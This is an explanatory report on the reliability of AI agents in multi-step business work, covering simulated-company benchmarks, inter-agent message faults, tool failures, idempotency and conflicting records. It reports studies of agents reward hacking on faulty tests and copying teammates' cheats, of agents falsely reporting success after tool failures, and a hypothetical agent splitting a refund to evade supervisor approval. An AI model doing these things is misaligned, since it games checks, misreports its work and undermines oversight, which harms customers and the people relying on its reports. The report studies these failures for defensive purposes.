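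The compounding formula doesn't account for any of these failures, because it would give a chain of perfect steps a success rate of 100%. The mistake is in how the steps fit together, so a tester won't find it by grading each step separately. An early example is TravelPlanner, a test of travel itineraries that Albayaydh and colleagues discuss. GPT-4 met individual requirements, such as a budget, far more often than it met all of them together, and only 0.6% of its finished plans succeeded. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but researchers have found similar failures in newer models running simulated companies.

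*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a start-up with eight employees and $200,000 to manage for one simulated year. The agent accepts contracts, assigns employees to them and has to cover a payroll that rises with every completed contract. About a third of the clients pay well, but once the agent accepts their contract, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. These clients aren't labelled, so the agent has to identify them from its own past failures. It sees only the last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notepad.

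Each model ran the company three times. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven of the twelve models finished below their starting capital on average. Failing to spot the trap clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never listed a client to avoid in its notes.

Agents also failed because they took on too many contracts at once. An employee who works on two contracts gives each half the time, so a contract that is feasible alone can miss its deadline once the agent accepts a second one. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting them, and it averaged about seven at once over the run. He et al. treat this as a gap between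 reasoning and execution, but their prompt also recommended running several tasks at once where possible, which may have contributed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test, made a clearer mistake when it accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist.

### 500 days in charge of a company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) makes the simulation longer and less predictable. The agent runs a subscription software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends if cash falls below zero. It has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and a business database of 19 tables. The simulation hides customer satisfaction and willingness to pay. Costs appear at once, but the revenue they bring may arrive weeks later, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

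Chen and colleagues rank sixteen models by each model's best of three runs. The table shows six of these models and a simple program that uses no language model.

| System | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 runs |
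| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 runs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 runs |

Only three models ever finished with more than they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. Ranking by the best run hides how erratic the leaders were. GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models, yet its other two companies failed around day 190. (These figures come from the current version of the paper. The Decoder reported a best run of $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5 from an earlier version, and the two sets of results are not comparable.)

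The rule-based program keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It beat every model, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers tried many settings of the program in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each agent had to find its strategy while running the company. Still, the result is relevant to any company whose process is stable enough to write down as rules.

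The more successful agents identified the best advertising channel for each customer group, forecast their cash more accurately and wrote more contingency plans. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its strategy late in its best run, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting. There were too few models to tell whether these differences caused the success.

Even when Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished above its starting cash. This suggests that coordinating many decisions was hard from the start, although a new company also has less time to earn back its spending in 50 days. Removing the competitor helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 considerably. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' minimal scaffold, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are built for programming, and in both the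 agents took far fewer actions per simulated day.

Neither simulation included a GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, and the length of tasks that models can complete has been growing fast enough that newer models may well do better.

### When messages between agents go wrong

Companies often divide a workflow among several agents. One might read the order record, another check the refund against the policy, and a third decide whether to approve it. Each handover adds a step that can fail, and the receiving agent may have no way to check whether the message is correct and complete.

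In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by disrupting messages between agents. They used 100 tasks from online shopping, site administration, a discussion forum, programming and office work, with three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Some messages were lost or late, and others had missing, altered or outdated content. Of 15,882 runs with such a fault, 80.2% failed. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in daily use, because all these runs contained a fault.

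The success of disrupted runs depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. In the sequential arrangement, a worker agent gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that decides. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates the work and checks the results. About 3% of disrupted runs succeeded in each of these. The flat arrangement adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent, and 53% succeeded. Switching to the flat arrangement made between 19% and 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching to another of the three models did so for less than 5%.

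The direct line helped only when it carried information that the fault had not affected. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat arrangement raised the success rate by 66 percentage points. When the fault struck before the worker had the evidence, the gain was below one point, because the evidence was missing from both lines. The researchers designed the direct line to bypass the fault at the handover, so the size of the gain partly reflects their setup. In a company, one network outage could cut both lines.

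In the same study, the recovery rate r depended on whether the worker had another chance to find the lost information. In site administration tasks, the worker looks things up repeatedly, so it may come across that information again. DeepSeek's agents lost a lookup result in 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical arrangements. The worker later received another table of results in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. None of the 110 matching runs succeeded when the lost message was the final handover of evidence, which came after the lookups had ended.

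Partly delivered messages often go unnoticed, unlike missing ones. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by partial content gave no immediate sign of trouble. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had arrived without three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. This strict standard raises the failure rates, though an auditor looking at a refund would probably apply it too.

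Zhou and colleagues also tried two methods of protection. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates rescued 68% of 106 failed runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing rescued the other 32%. The two methods rescued different runs, so a company needs both. Neither method helped when the same fault also reached every source of replacement evidence.

### How cheating spreads

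Agents can also pass on bad behaviour even when every message arrives intact. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents were told not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

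Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Labelling cheats as rejected gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

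Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the acceptance label as permission, which fits the finding that they were much more likely to copy the same code when it was labeled as accepted. They may also copy a cheat because it is the only code in the record that passes the faulty test, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Both could happen in a refund department. Suppose an agent splits a $160 refund into two payments of $80 to stay below the limit for supervisor approval, and the case log marks the refund as completed. Other agents that check the log for similar cases would find a method that works and appears to be officially approved.

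Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by warning others early. In teams where nobody had labelled the cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. After the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first spread, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem in the same networks, no agent cheated.

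The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the percentages mostly describe that model. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one company's models may not always be safer. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. How often a first cheat arises in company workflows, and whether it spreads there, is unknown.

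### When a second agent helps

A reviewing agent can be worth adding if it corrects more mistakes than the extra handover introduces. Suppose an agent completes 82% of refunds correctly, and handing them to a reviewer spoils 5% of all cases. Assuming the reviewer never mistakes a correct refund for a wrong one, it has to correct about 24% of the wrong refunds to keep the success rate at 82%. If it corrects 80% of them, the success rate rises to 92%.

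Which of these happens depends largely on what the reviewer can see. Like the human supervisor, it has to open the order record to find a wrong amount. But a second agent built on the same model may misread the record in the same way, in which case its review adds little to the first agent's judgment.

Checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment avoid that problem. Albayaydh and colleagues report that about 10% of the plans stronger reasoning models produced on the travel-planning test were successful, and that combining the models with critics and formal verifiers, which test a plan against its requirements, raised this to about 65%. For the refund, an ordinary program can compare the amount with the payment record and block anything higher.

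## What happens when a tool fails, stalls or returns a wrong answer?

A program that compares each refund with the payment record can block a wrong amount only if the payment system responds with correct data. But servers sometimes time out, logins expire, and databases return old values. The right next step depends on the kind of fault and how long it will last, and the agent often has to guess both.

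### Kinds of fault and how long they last

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified faults from bug reports. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had GPT-4o sort 57,240 of them. Most didn't concern a failure, but 13,824 described one whose kind and duration the model could determine.

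| Kind of fault | Example in a refund | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The payment system answers "access denied" | 71% |
| Incorrect output | The order lookup returns plausible but wrong details | 14% |
| No reply | The payment call hangs and nothing comes back | 8% |
| Invalid output | The amount arrives as a word instead of a number | 4% |
| Delay | The order record arrives after 30 seconds | 2% |
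| Minor mistake | One digit of the order number is wrong | 1% |

Incorrect outputs and minor mistakes are silent faults, meaning the result is wrong but looks valid and raises no error. Invalid output is silent only if the scaffold doesn't check results against the expected format.

A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a transient fault goes away by itself. Permanent faults made up 91% of the failures in the threads and transient ones less than 1%. The mix of faults in daily use is probably very different, because few developers file a bug report about a timeout that disappears on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile.

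Retrying usually fixes a transient fault but won't fix a permanent one, which needs another tool or a person. An intermittent fault can return after a successful retry. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a scaffold that matches its response to the type of fault. It completed 98.8% of runs on 100 simulated tasks, against 94.5% for one that only retried. When each scaffold had only one recovery attempt, the gap widened, with completion rates of 94.0% and 85.3%. The designers knew in advance which faults would occur, so a company's own faults may be harder to classify.

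### A test built from real bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues built a test using MCP-Injector, their software that sits between an agent and its tools. At the agent's first tool call, MCP-Injector picks a type of fault at random, with each type as likely as it was in the bug reports. It then blocks, delays or alters the tool results to produce that fault.

The agents worked on 25 tasks, such as looking up car prices or converting units. The researchers combined two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, with three scaffolds: the one from the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. Each combination attempted every task three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with the injector adding faults, for 1,350 runs in total. GPT-4o mini graded every finished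 run five times, and the researchers used the median grade.

Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 93% of the runs with faults, so most of the loss came from poor answers. Even among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. A manager who tracks only the number of completed tasks would barely detect this decline.

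Agents generally treated permanent faults as temporary. One agent looking up car prices got "access denied" from all three of its tools. It considered that it might lack permission, but kept retrying with slightly different inputs until it ran out of turns. Other agents answered from memory. One converted every unit without calling a tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Answering from memory can work for unit conversions, but not for an order record that exists only in a shop's database.

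The larger model tolerated faults no better than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, and the larger model finished 91.1% of runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. About half of that gap also appeared in runs without faults, and the rest could be chance. The scaffold may matter more, since LangChain agents lost the least, but the evidence is weak, partly because the MCP-Bench scaffold made more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

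These results call for caution because a permanent fault in MCP-Injector affects every tool and every later call in the run. In the most common case, all of the agent's tools returned errors from beginning to end. An agent can't look up a car price without working tools, and the best it can do is report that they are down. One agent did roughly that, offered to try another approach, and scored zero on every measure. The larger model therefore had few chances to show that it was better at recovering. Both models are also fairly old, come from one family and could handle only 16,000 tokens of text at a time, so the finding about size may not apply to current models.

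### Why the Princeton study found most models robust

Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 20% and found that most of their fifteen models lost little accuracy. The duration of the faults probably explains most of the difference between this result and MCP-Injector's. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, the chance that a step is still blocked is 4% after one retry and 0.8% after two. Under a permanent fault in MCP-Injector, every retry fails.

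*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) supports this explanation. Kraishan injected a single fault into each of 24 multi-step tasks, using six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task left the same records behind only 63.3% of the time. With a timeout, the figure was 59.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A missing tool, the one fault that no retry could undo, lowered it to 39.9%. Comparing the faulty runs with a perfect score, instead of with repeated fault-free runs, would have made the timeout appear to cause a drop of about 40 percentage points rather than about 4.

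The kinds of fault differed too. The Princeton faults were failed connections, logins and tool calls, most of which an agent can recognise from an error message, whereas almost a fifth of the MCP-Injector faults were wrong or invalid results.

Differences between the models are a less convincing explanation, because the Princeton study included models as old as GPT-4 Turbo and most of its models scored close to the maximum for fault tolerance. The scoring method also does not explain much of the gap. The robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use would be 3.23/8.08, or 0.40, for MCP-Injector, still far from the maximum of 1. Scoring may have widened the gap, though, because the graders in the MCP-Injector study gave little credit for honestly reporting a failure.

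The two studies are therefore compatible, because an agent can cope well with a payment system that drops one call in five and still fail when the system stays down all afternoon. The shop can check its server logs to see whether dropped calls or long outages happen more often.

### Fault tests on newer models

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varies the duration and visibility of faults separately, which makes their effects easier to tell apart. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each fault occurs at a chosen point in the task, and every model gets the same false result or error message. In three quarters of the tasks, the agent can get around a broken tool by using others. In the rest, the right response to a permanent fault is to stop.

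The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed, first with a standard prompt and then with one that warned about tool failures.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Transient error | Permanent error | Transient silent fault | Permanent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
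| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 55.5 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Permanent errors did more damage than transient ones, as the comparison with Princeton would suggest. But when the fault was silent and the agent had only the standard prompt, it made almost no difference whether the fault was permanent or transient. A second call would have fixed a transient silent fault, but the agent had no reason to make one.

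The warning restored Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance almost completely after transient errors. It also helped both Claude and Gemini with silent faults, though Claude still failed on most tasks that had one. GPT-5.5 completed 70.0% of tasks without faults, but averaged 31.2% across the four types of fault, or 43.6% with the warning. Zhu and colleagues found that tolerance to faults improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than basic ability to complete tasks. This is better evidence on the effect of model size than the MCP-Injector result, because in ToolMaze the agent can still do something useful.

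Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, studied why agents fail to recover from tool faults. Each of their 1,106 tasks contained a fault, but the agent could still reach the correct answer, for example by retrying, using another tool or comparing two sources. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 41.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

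On a sample of 200 tasks, five models did 35 to 50 percentage points better when the tools worked. The researchers then had the agents retry the tasks they had failed, either with an explanation of what was wrong with the tool or with ten more turns and no explanation. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% with the explanation but only 52.0% with the extra turns, and the other models showed a similar pattern. So these agents could usually work around a fault once they knew what it was. Their main weakness was diagnosing the fault, and extra turns did little to help with that.

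The shop can make failures easier to diagnose by writing better error messages. A message such as "refund rejected because this order was already refunded on 3 May" gives an agent enough information to stop, while "error 409" does not. Tools often don't provide this detail. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an audit of MCP servers in which structured error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

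Neither benchmark included a GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, and those may well be better at diagnosis.

### Wrong results that look right

Kraishan measured how often agents notice explicit errors and silent faults, which changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of runs with a silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked correctly, so in some of the 58.8% they would probably have reported a problem even without the fault.

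No agent could catch every wrong answer that a tool returns without an error message. If the order record shows $120 instead of $160 and nothing else mentions the price, the agent can't know that the number is wrong. But many wrong values conflict with something the agent has already read, so it could often notice them. For example, a tool might return a shorter list than it did a moment earlier.

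In Kraishan's study, models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without such reasoning. They changed their plans more often after a fault but recovered no more often. Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, but this made no measurable difference. The warning in ToolMaze did help several stronger models. Both the prompts and the models differed, so it is unclear which explains the contrast. A company should therefore test such an instruction before relying on it.

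Silent faults hardly changed the final records in Kraishan's tasks, because a wrong value often affected only what the agent told the user. A wrong value matters more in a refund, because the agent pays the amount it reads.

Software outside the model can catch some of these errors. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests a monitor that attaches a note to a suspicious tool result, naming the property that the result violates and the tools that could help. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the monitor raised the success rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9% to 28.1%, so the agents still failed on most tasks. The shop could write similar rules, such as that a delivery can't come before its order. Such rules only catch errors that someone has thought of in advance.

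An agent can also invent a result after a tool fails. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models tasks in which a required tool had already failed, and had people check 3,600 of the responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely reported success. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and an "evidence contract", which ties claims of success to the evidence for them, reduced it to 0.8%. The tasks tested only the response just after a failure, so the rates don't show how often agents make false reports over a whole workflow. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found the same behaviour in multi-step tasks with a real file system and database. Invented results became less frequent when a second model compared the agent's claims with the tool outputs.

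In a refund department, an ordinary program can do part of this job by holding back the message that the money is on its way until the payment system shows the payment.

### When the confirmation never arrives

Suppose the agent orders the $160 refund for the broken grinder and gets no response. It can't tell from the silence whether the order never reached the payment system, the system is still working on it, or the system paid and the confirmation was lost.

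When an agent requests a payment and can't tell whether it went through, trying again may pay the customer twice. If the agent assumes the payment succeeded when it didn't, the ticket is closed and the customer gets nothing. If it stops, it avoids both mistakes, but the customer has to wait until someone finds out what happened. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because it couldn't work out whether the payment went through without checking the payment system.

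One protection is idempotency, which makes it safe to retry a request because repeating it has no further effect. The scaffold, the software that runs the model, gives each refund a unique key and sends the same key with every attempt. The payment system records the keys it has processed and doesn't pay again if it receives one of them a second time. The scaffold has to create the key, because the model might make up a new one for each attempt and the customer could then be paid more than once. The key must also identify the particular refund, not just the customer and amount, or a customer owed equal refunds for two broken grinders would be paid only once.

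Reconciliation means checking the other system's records after a failure to find out what happened. The scaffold searches the payment system for a refund under that key. If it finds one, the agent can tell the customer and close the ticket. If there is no refund, the scaffold can send the request again. If the search is inconclusive, the case goes to a person. The second request still needs the original key, because a slow payment may go through just after the check.

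Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these protections separately. Xu replayed the actions proposed in 96 responses, which two language models had produced for 24 cases, under different scaffolds. The actions added alerts, updated support tickets or changed a case's status. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. Of these, 4,000 were fault-free controls, and the rest tested faults such as crashes, lost replies, duplicate requests and storage errors. A separate record in the target system showed what had actually happened.

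In trials with either a duplicate request or a crash after the action, the full scaffold repeated an action in 0 of 200 cases. Each of three simpler scaffolds repeated one in 117 of 200. When Xu kept idempotency but switched off reconciliation, the scaffold still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crash cases it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place.

A follow-up experiment tested lost and delayed replies. These are the Linux results for 100 trials of each scaffold.

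| Scaffold | Repeated actions | Outcome left unclear | Completed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler scaffolds | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Idempotency without reconciliation | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Idempotency and reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In 34 trials, the target system prevented the simpler scaffolds from carrying out an action twice. It changed a case's status only if the case was still in the expected state, so it rejected the second request. The shop can get the same protection by having its payment system refuse to refund an order that is already fully refunded.

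The full scaffold handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, or 3 instead of about 21 on the slower of the two test machines. Three per second is more than 10,000 an hour, which is enough for a shop with 1,000 refunds a month but might be too slow for a large payment company. The full scaffold also marks an action as complete only after saving evidence of it, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

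The trials replayed stored responses, so they show what a scaffold can do, not how a model behaves after a lost reply. The hundreds of trials also repeat the same 24 cases, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of different tasks would. One researcher built both the scaffolds and the target system, which honoured every idempotency key. A real payment system may not, and MCP, as the NSA noted, doesn't enforce idempotency. The shop has to check that its payment system honours these keys before it lets an agent retry payments.

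### When a tool's interface changes

Some faults begin when a supplier updates a tool's software, for example by renaming a field, moving a value to another part of the result or switching a price from dollars to cents. For the agent, this is a permanent fault, because the tool will not match its description until someone updates one of them.

Agents usually cope when a change to a tool causes an error. In Kraishan's study, a tool rejected a call as if one of its inputs had been renamed. Agents noticed this in 91.2% of runs and took about two extra steps on average. Their final records differed little from those of fault-free runs. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most models did well after changes to names and formats.

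Tian and colleagues tested a wider range of changes and got worse results. The twelve models solved an average of 42% of tasks when a tool no longer matched its description, for example because of a new unit or data type. They solved 58% when only the form of the result had changed, for example when a number now came with its unit attached, and 26% when the software between agent and tool lost or altered the agent's inputs. Each type of change was tested on different tasks, so these numbers are only a rough guide to which changes are hardest.

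A change to a tool can cause expensive mistakes without producing an error message. If the payment tool used to expect dollars and now expects cents, an agent that enters 160 for a $160 refund pays the customer $1.60. A format check won't catch the mistake, because 160 is a valid number in either unit. Unlike an occasional random error, the mistake recurs in every refund until someone notices. The shop can limit the damage by having a program compare the amount paid with the amount approved, and by rerunning its test cases whenever a supplier updates a tool.

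### What a failed fault test proves

Suppose a tester makes the refund tool report success without sending any money, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The agent may have seen a record showing no payment and ignored it, or it may never have checked. The customer is misinformed either way, but the fixes differ. The scaffold can fetch the record automatically if the agent didn't check, but that won't help if the agent saw the record and ignored it.

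He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that a test shows that agents ignore contrary evidence only if the evidence reached the agent before it first relied on the false result. They added four kinds of silent fault to the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, using only cases in which the agent could have discovered the error in time. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in a total of 1,191 runs with faults. A model received the faulty version of a task only after solving the normal one.

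In one fault, which closely resembles the false refund, the agent tries to change a flight booking, and the tool reports success but leaves the booking as it was. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs, the agent never saw the unchanged booking, and in 27 it saw the booking only after relying on the report. In only the remaining 17 did the agent rely on the report despite evidence that it was false.

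Most of the failures therefore came from not checking the booking, and the models differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. GPT-5.6 Terra relied on it in all 25 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all 30. Removing a small cue that prompted agents to read the booking again raised reliance on the false report from 76 of the 115 runs to all 115.

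Another fault gives much stronger evidence that agents ignore information they already have. The tool returned a booking in which the return flight came before the outbound flight. Agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs, even though both dates were in the same result. Fetching more records would not have prevented this, but a simple program that compares the two dates would have.

The agent's last message is a poor measure of recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs in which the agent saw too late that the booking was unchanged, it no longer treated the false report as true at the end. But it had already acted on the report or passed it on to the customer, and changing its conclusion didn't undo that. To count a refund as recovered, a tester has to check that the customer has the right amount of money and knows it.

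Language models that grade such tests also make mistakes. He et al. gave one LLM judge a description of the fault and asked whether the agent had relied on it. The judge assessed 20 runs in which the agent had not, and wrongly answered yes for 16 of them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that two LLM judges often disagreed about how to classify an agent's behaviour, but agreed much more closely when they only had to compare its final answer with a known correct one. For a refund, the correct answer is the amount that should appear in the payment record.

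## What happens when records and rules are scattered, outdated or in conflict?

An agent can check a refund against the payment record only if it has found the right record. In many companies that is hard even when every tool works. The order may be in one system, the payment in another, and the refund policy in a folder that also holds three older versions. A lookup returns whatever is stored, even if it is outdated, without reporting an error, so the agent has to work out which results apply to the case.

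### Why finding a document isn't enough

The customer with the broken coffee grinder might be number 1042 in the order system but "cust-01042", under her maiden name, in the payment system. An agent that finds a similar name still has to confirm that both records belong to the same person, or it may refund a stranger. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with six companies that were building agents to query their data. Mismatched identifiers were one of four recurring difficulties. The others were data spread over several database systems, facts buried in free text, and questions that require specialist knowledge, such as which share price to use when calculating volatility.

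Copies of the same record can also disagree. If the warehouse system copies orders only once a night, it may still list the grinder as undelivered after the courier has confirmed delivery. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated company workspaces containing chats, emails, reports and slides, calls this a cross-source conflict. In what it calls a temporal conflict, a record has been revised several times and the agent needs the version that applied at a particular time. For a refund, the agent needs the price on the day of purchase, even if the shop has changed it twice since.

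A company's own safeguards can also leave an agent using outdated rules. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent at a financial institution that kept demanding extra identity checks from customers who no longer needed them. The new policy was already in force, but an employee still had to approve it before the agent could use it. Until then, the agent correctly retrieved the old policy because it was the latest approved version.

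An agent that always chooses the newest document can also make mistakes. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 for purchases made from 1 June onwards. A customer who bought her grinder in late May still has 30 days, so the agent needs the old document. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from insurance, where an expired policy may still cover an accident that happened while it was in force.

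Two current rules can also contradict each other because they cover different regions or products. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to match tax payments to the right periods. When it searched for those words, the top result was an irrelevant document about tax overpayments for a different product. Search engines rank documents by how closely they match a query, which is a poor guide to whether a rule covers the case.

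Some facts an agent needs aren't recorded in any company system. A customer due a refund for a grinder may have closed the card she paid with, or she may prefer a new grinder to her money back. The agent has to ask her to find out.

### Fifty tasks from a payments company

*BizAgentBench*, published in October 2026, combines most of these problems in one test. Its researchers, most of whom work at the payments company Ant International, rebuilt a large payments firm's workflows, altering details and inventing records. The agent works through 50 tasks, such as paying suppliers in several currencies or reconciling receipts before an account application. It can access 789 documents, including current and historical rules. It starts with nine tools and uses them to find and call 601 others, whose instructions are scattered through the documents.

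The simulated customer has private facts that it reveals when the agent asks a relevant question, and it approves or rejects proposed transactions. Each approval covers one request on specific terms, so if the fee changes, the agent has to ask again. Some events, such as incoming refunds, happen on a schedule while the agent works.

A run succeeds only if it passes three kinds of check:

- **Goal:** the agent achieved what the customer asked for. In the grinder case, she has $160 and the ticket is closed.
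- **Process:** the agent met every requirement along the way, such as getting the supervisor's approval before paying.
- **Protection:** the agent left alone whatever it had no business changing, such as another customer's account.

Zhao and colleagues call a run that passes all three checks a strict success. Ordinary programs check the records and the full history of the run, so no language model has to judge the result. The agent can take any route that satisfies the rules. To make sure the tasks were solvable, the researchers ran a reference solution for each one. These solutions averaged 112 tool calls, far more than a refund would take.

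| Model | Goal | Process | Protection | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 79.3% | 87.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.0% |

When the two best models failed, it was mostly because they didn't reach the goal. Claude Opus 5 followed the rules in every run in which it reached the goal. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 97 of its 150 runs and broke a rule in five of those. Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 63 runs and broke a rule in 14 of them, so a test that checked only the outcome would have overstated its performance considerably more than that of the other two.

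GPT-6 Sol attempted each task three times and solved 40.0% of the tasks every time. That is 0.65 times its average success rate, a lower ratio than for any system in the *CRM-Agent-Bench* table above. The tasks differ too much from those in *CRM-Agent-Bench* for a strict comparison, but the result fits the expectation that long tasks are harder to solve repeatedly.

Claude Opus 5 attempted each task only once and solved 32, so its narrow lead over GPT-6 Sol could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. They also added their own constraints to the original workflows and linked the workflows through shared funds and deadlines, which probably makes the tasks harder than typical work at a payments company. Changing the model that simulated the customer had little effect. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate stayed between 30.7% and 36.0% across the four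 models they tried in that role.

### How a correct balance can hide a breach

In one task, a customer's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The customer owes an accountant a $60 retainer now and another $40 two minutes later. Some interest corrections will also bring money into the account. This is what one agent did:

| Event | Change | Balance | At least $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $60.00 | Yes |
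| Agent pays the retainer | −$60.00 | $0.00 | No |
| A refund arrives | +$18.66 | $18.66 | No |
| Agent posts an interest adjustment | +$50.00 | $68.66 | Yes |
| Agent pays the remaining amount | −$40.00 | $28.66 | Yes |

The run passes the goal check, since it ends with the accountant paid in full and $28.66 in the account, well above the minimum. But it fails the process check because the account was empty for a while, which the rule forbids. The payment tool did not reject the $60 payment.

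Whether this matters depends on what the rule is for. If the $20 only has to be there at the close of business, the agent did no harm. If it secures a guarantee, the customer had no cover until the adjustment arrived, and another charge during that time would have bounced. A company has to write down which kind of rule it has, because an agent that ends the day with the required balance may still have broken the second kind earlier.

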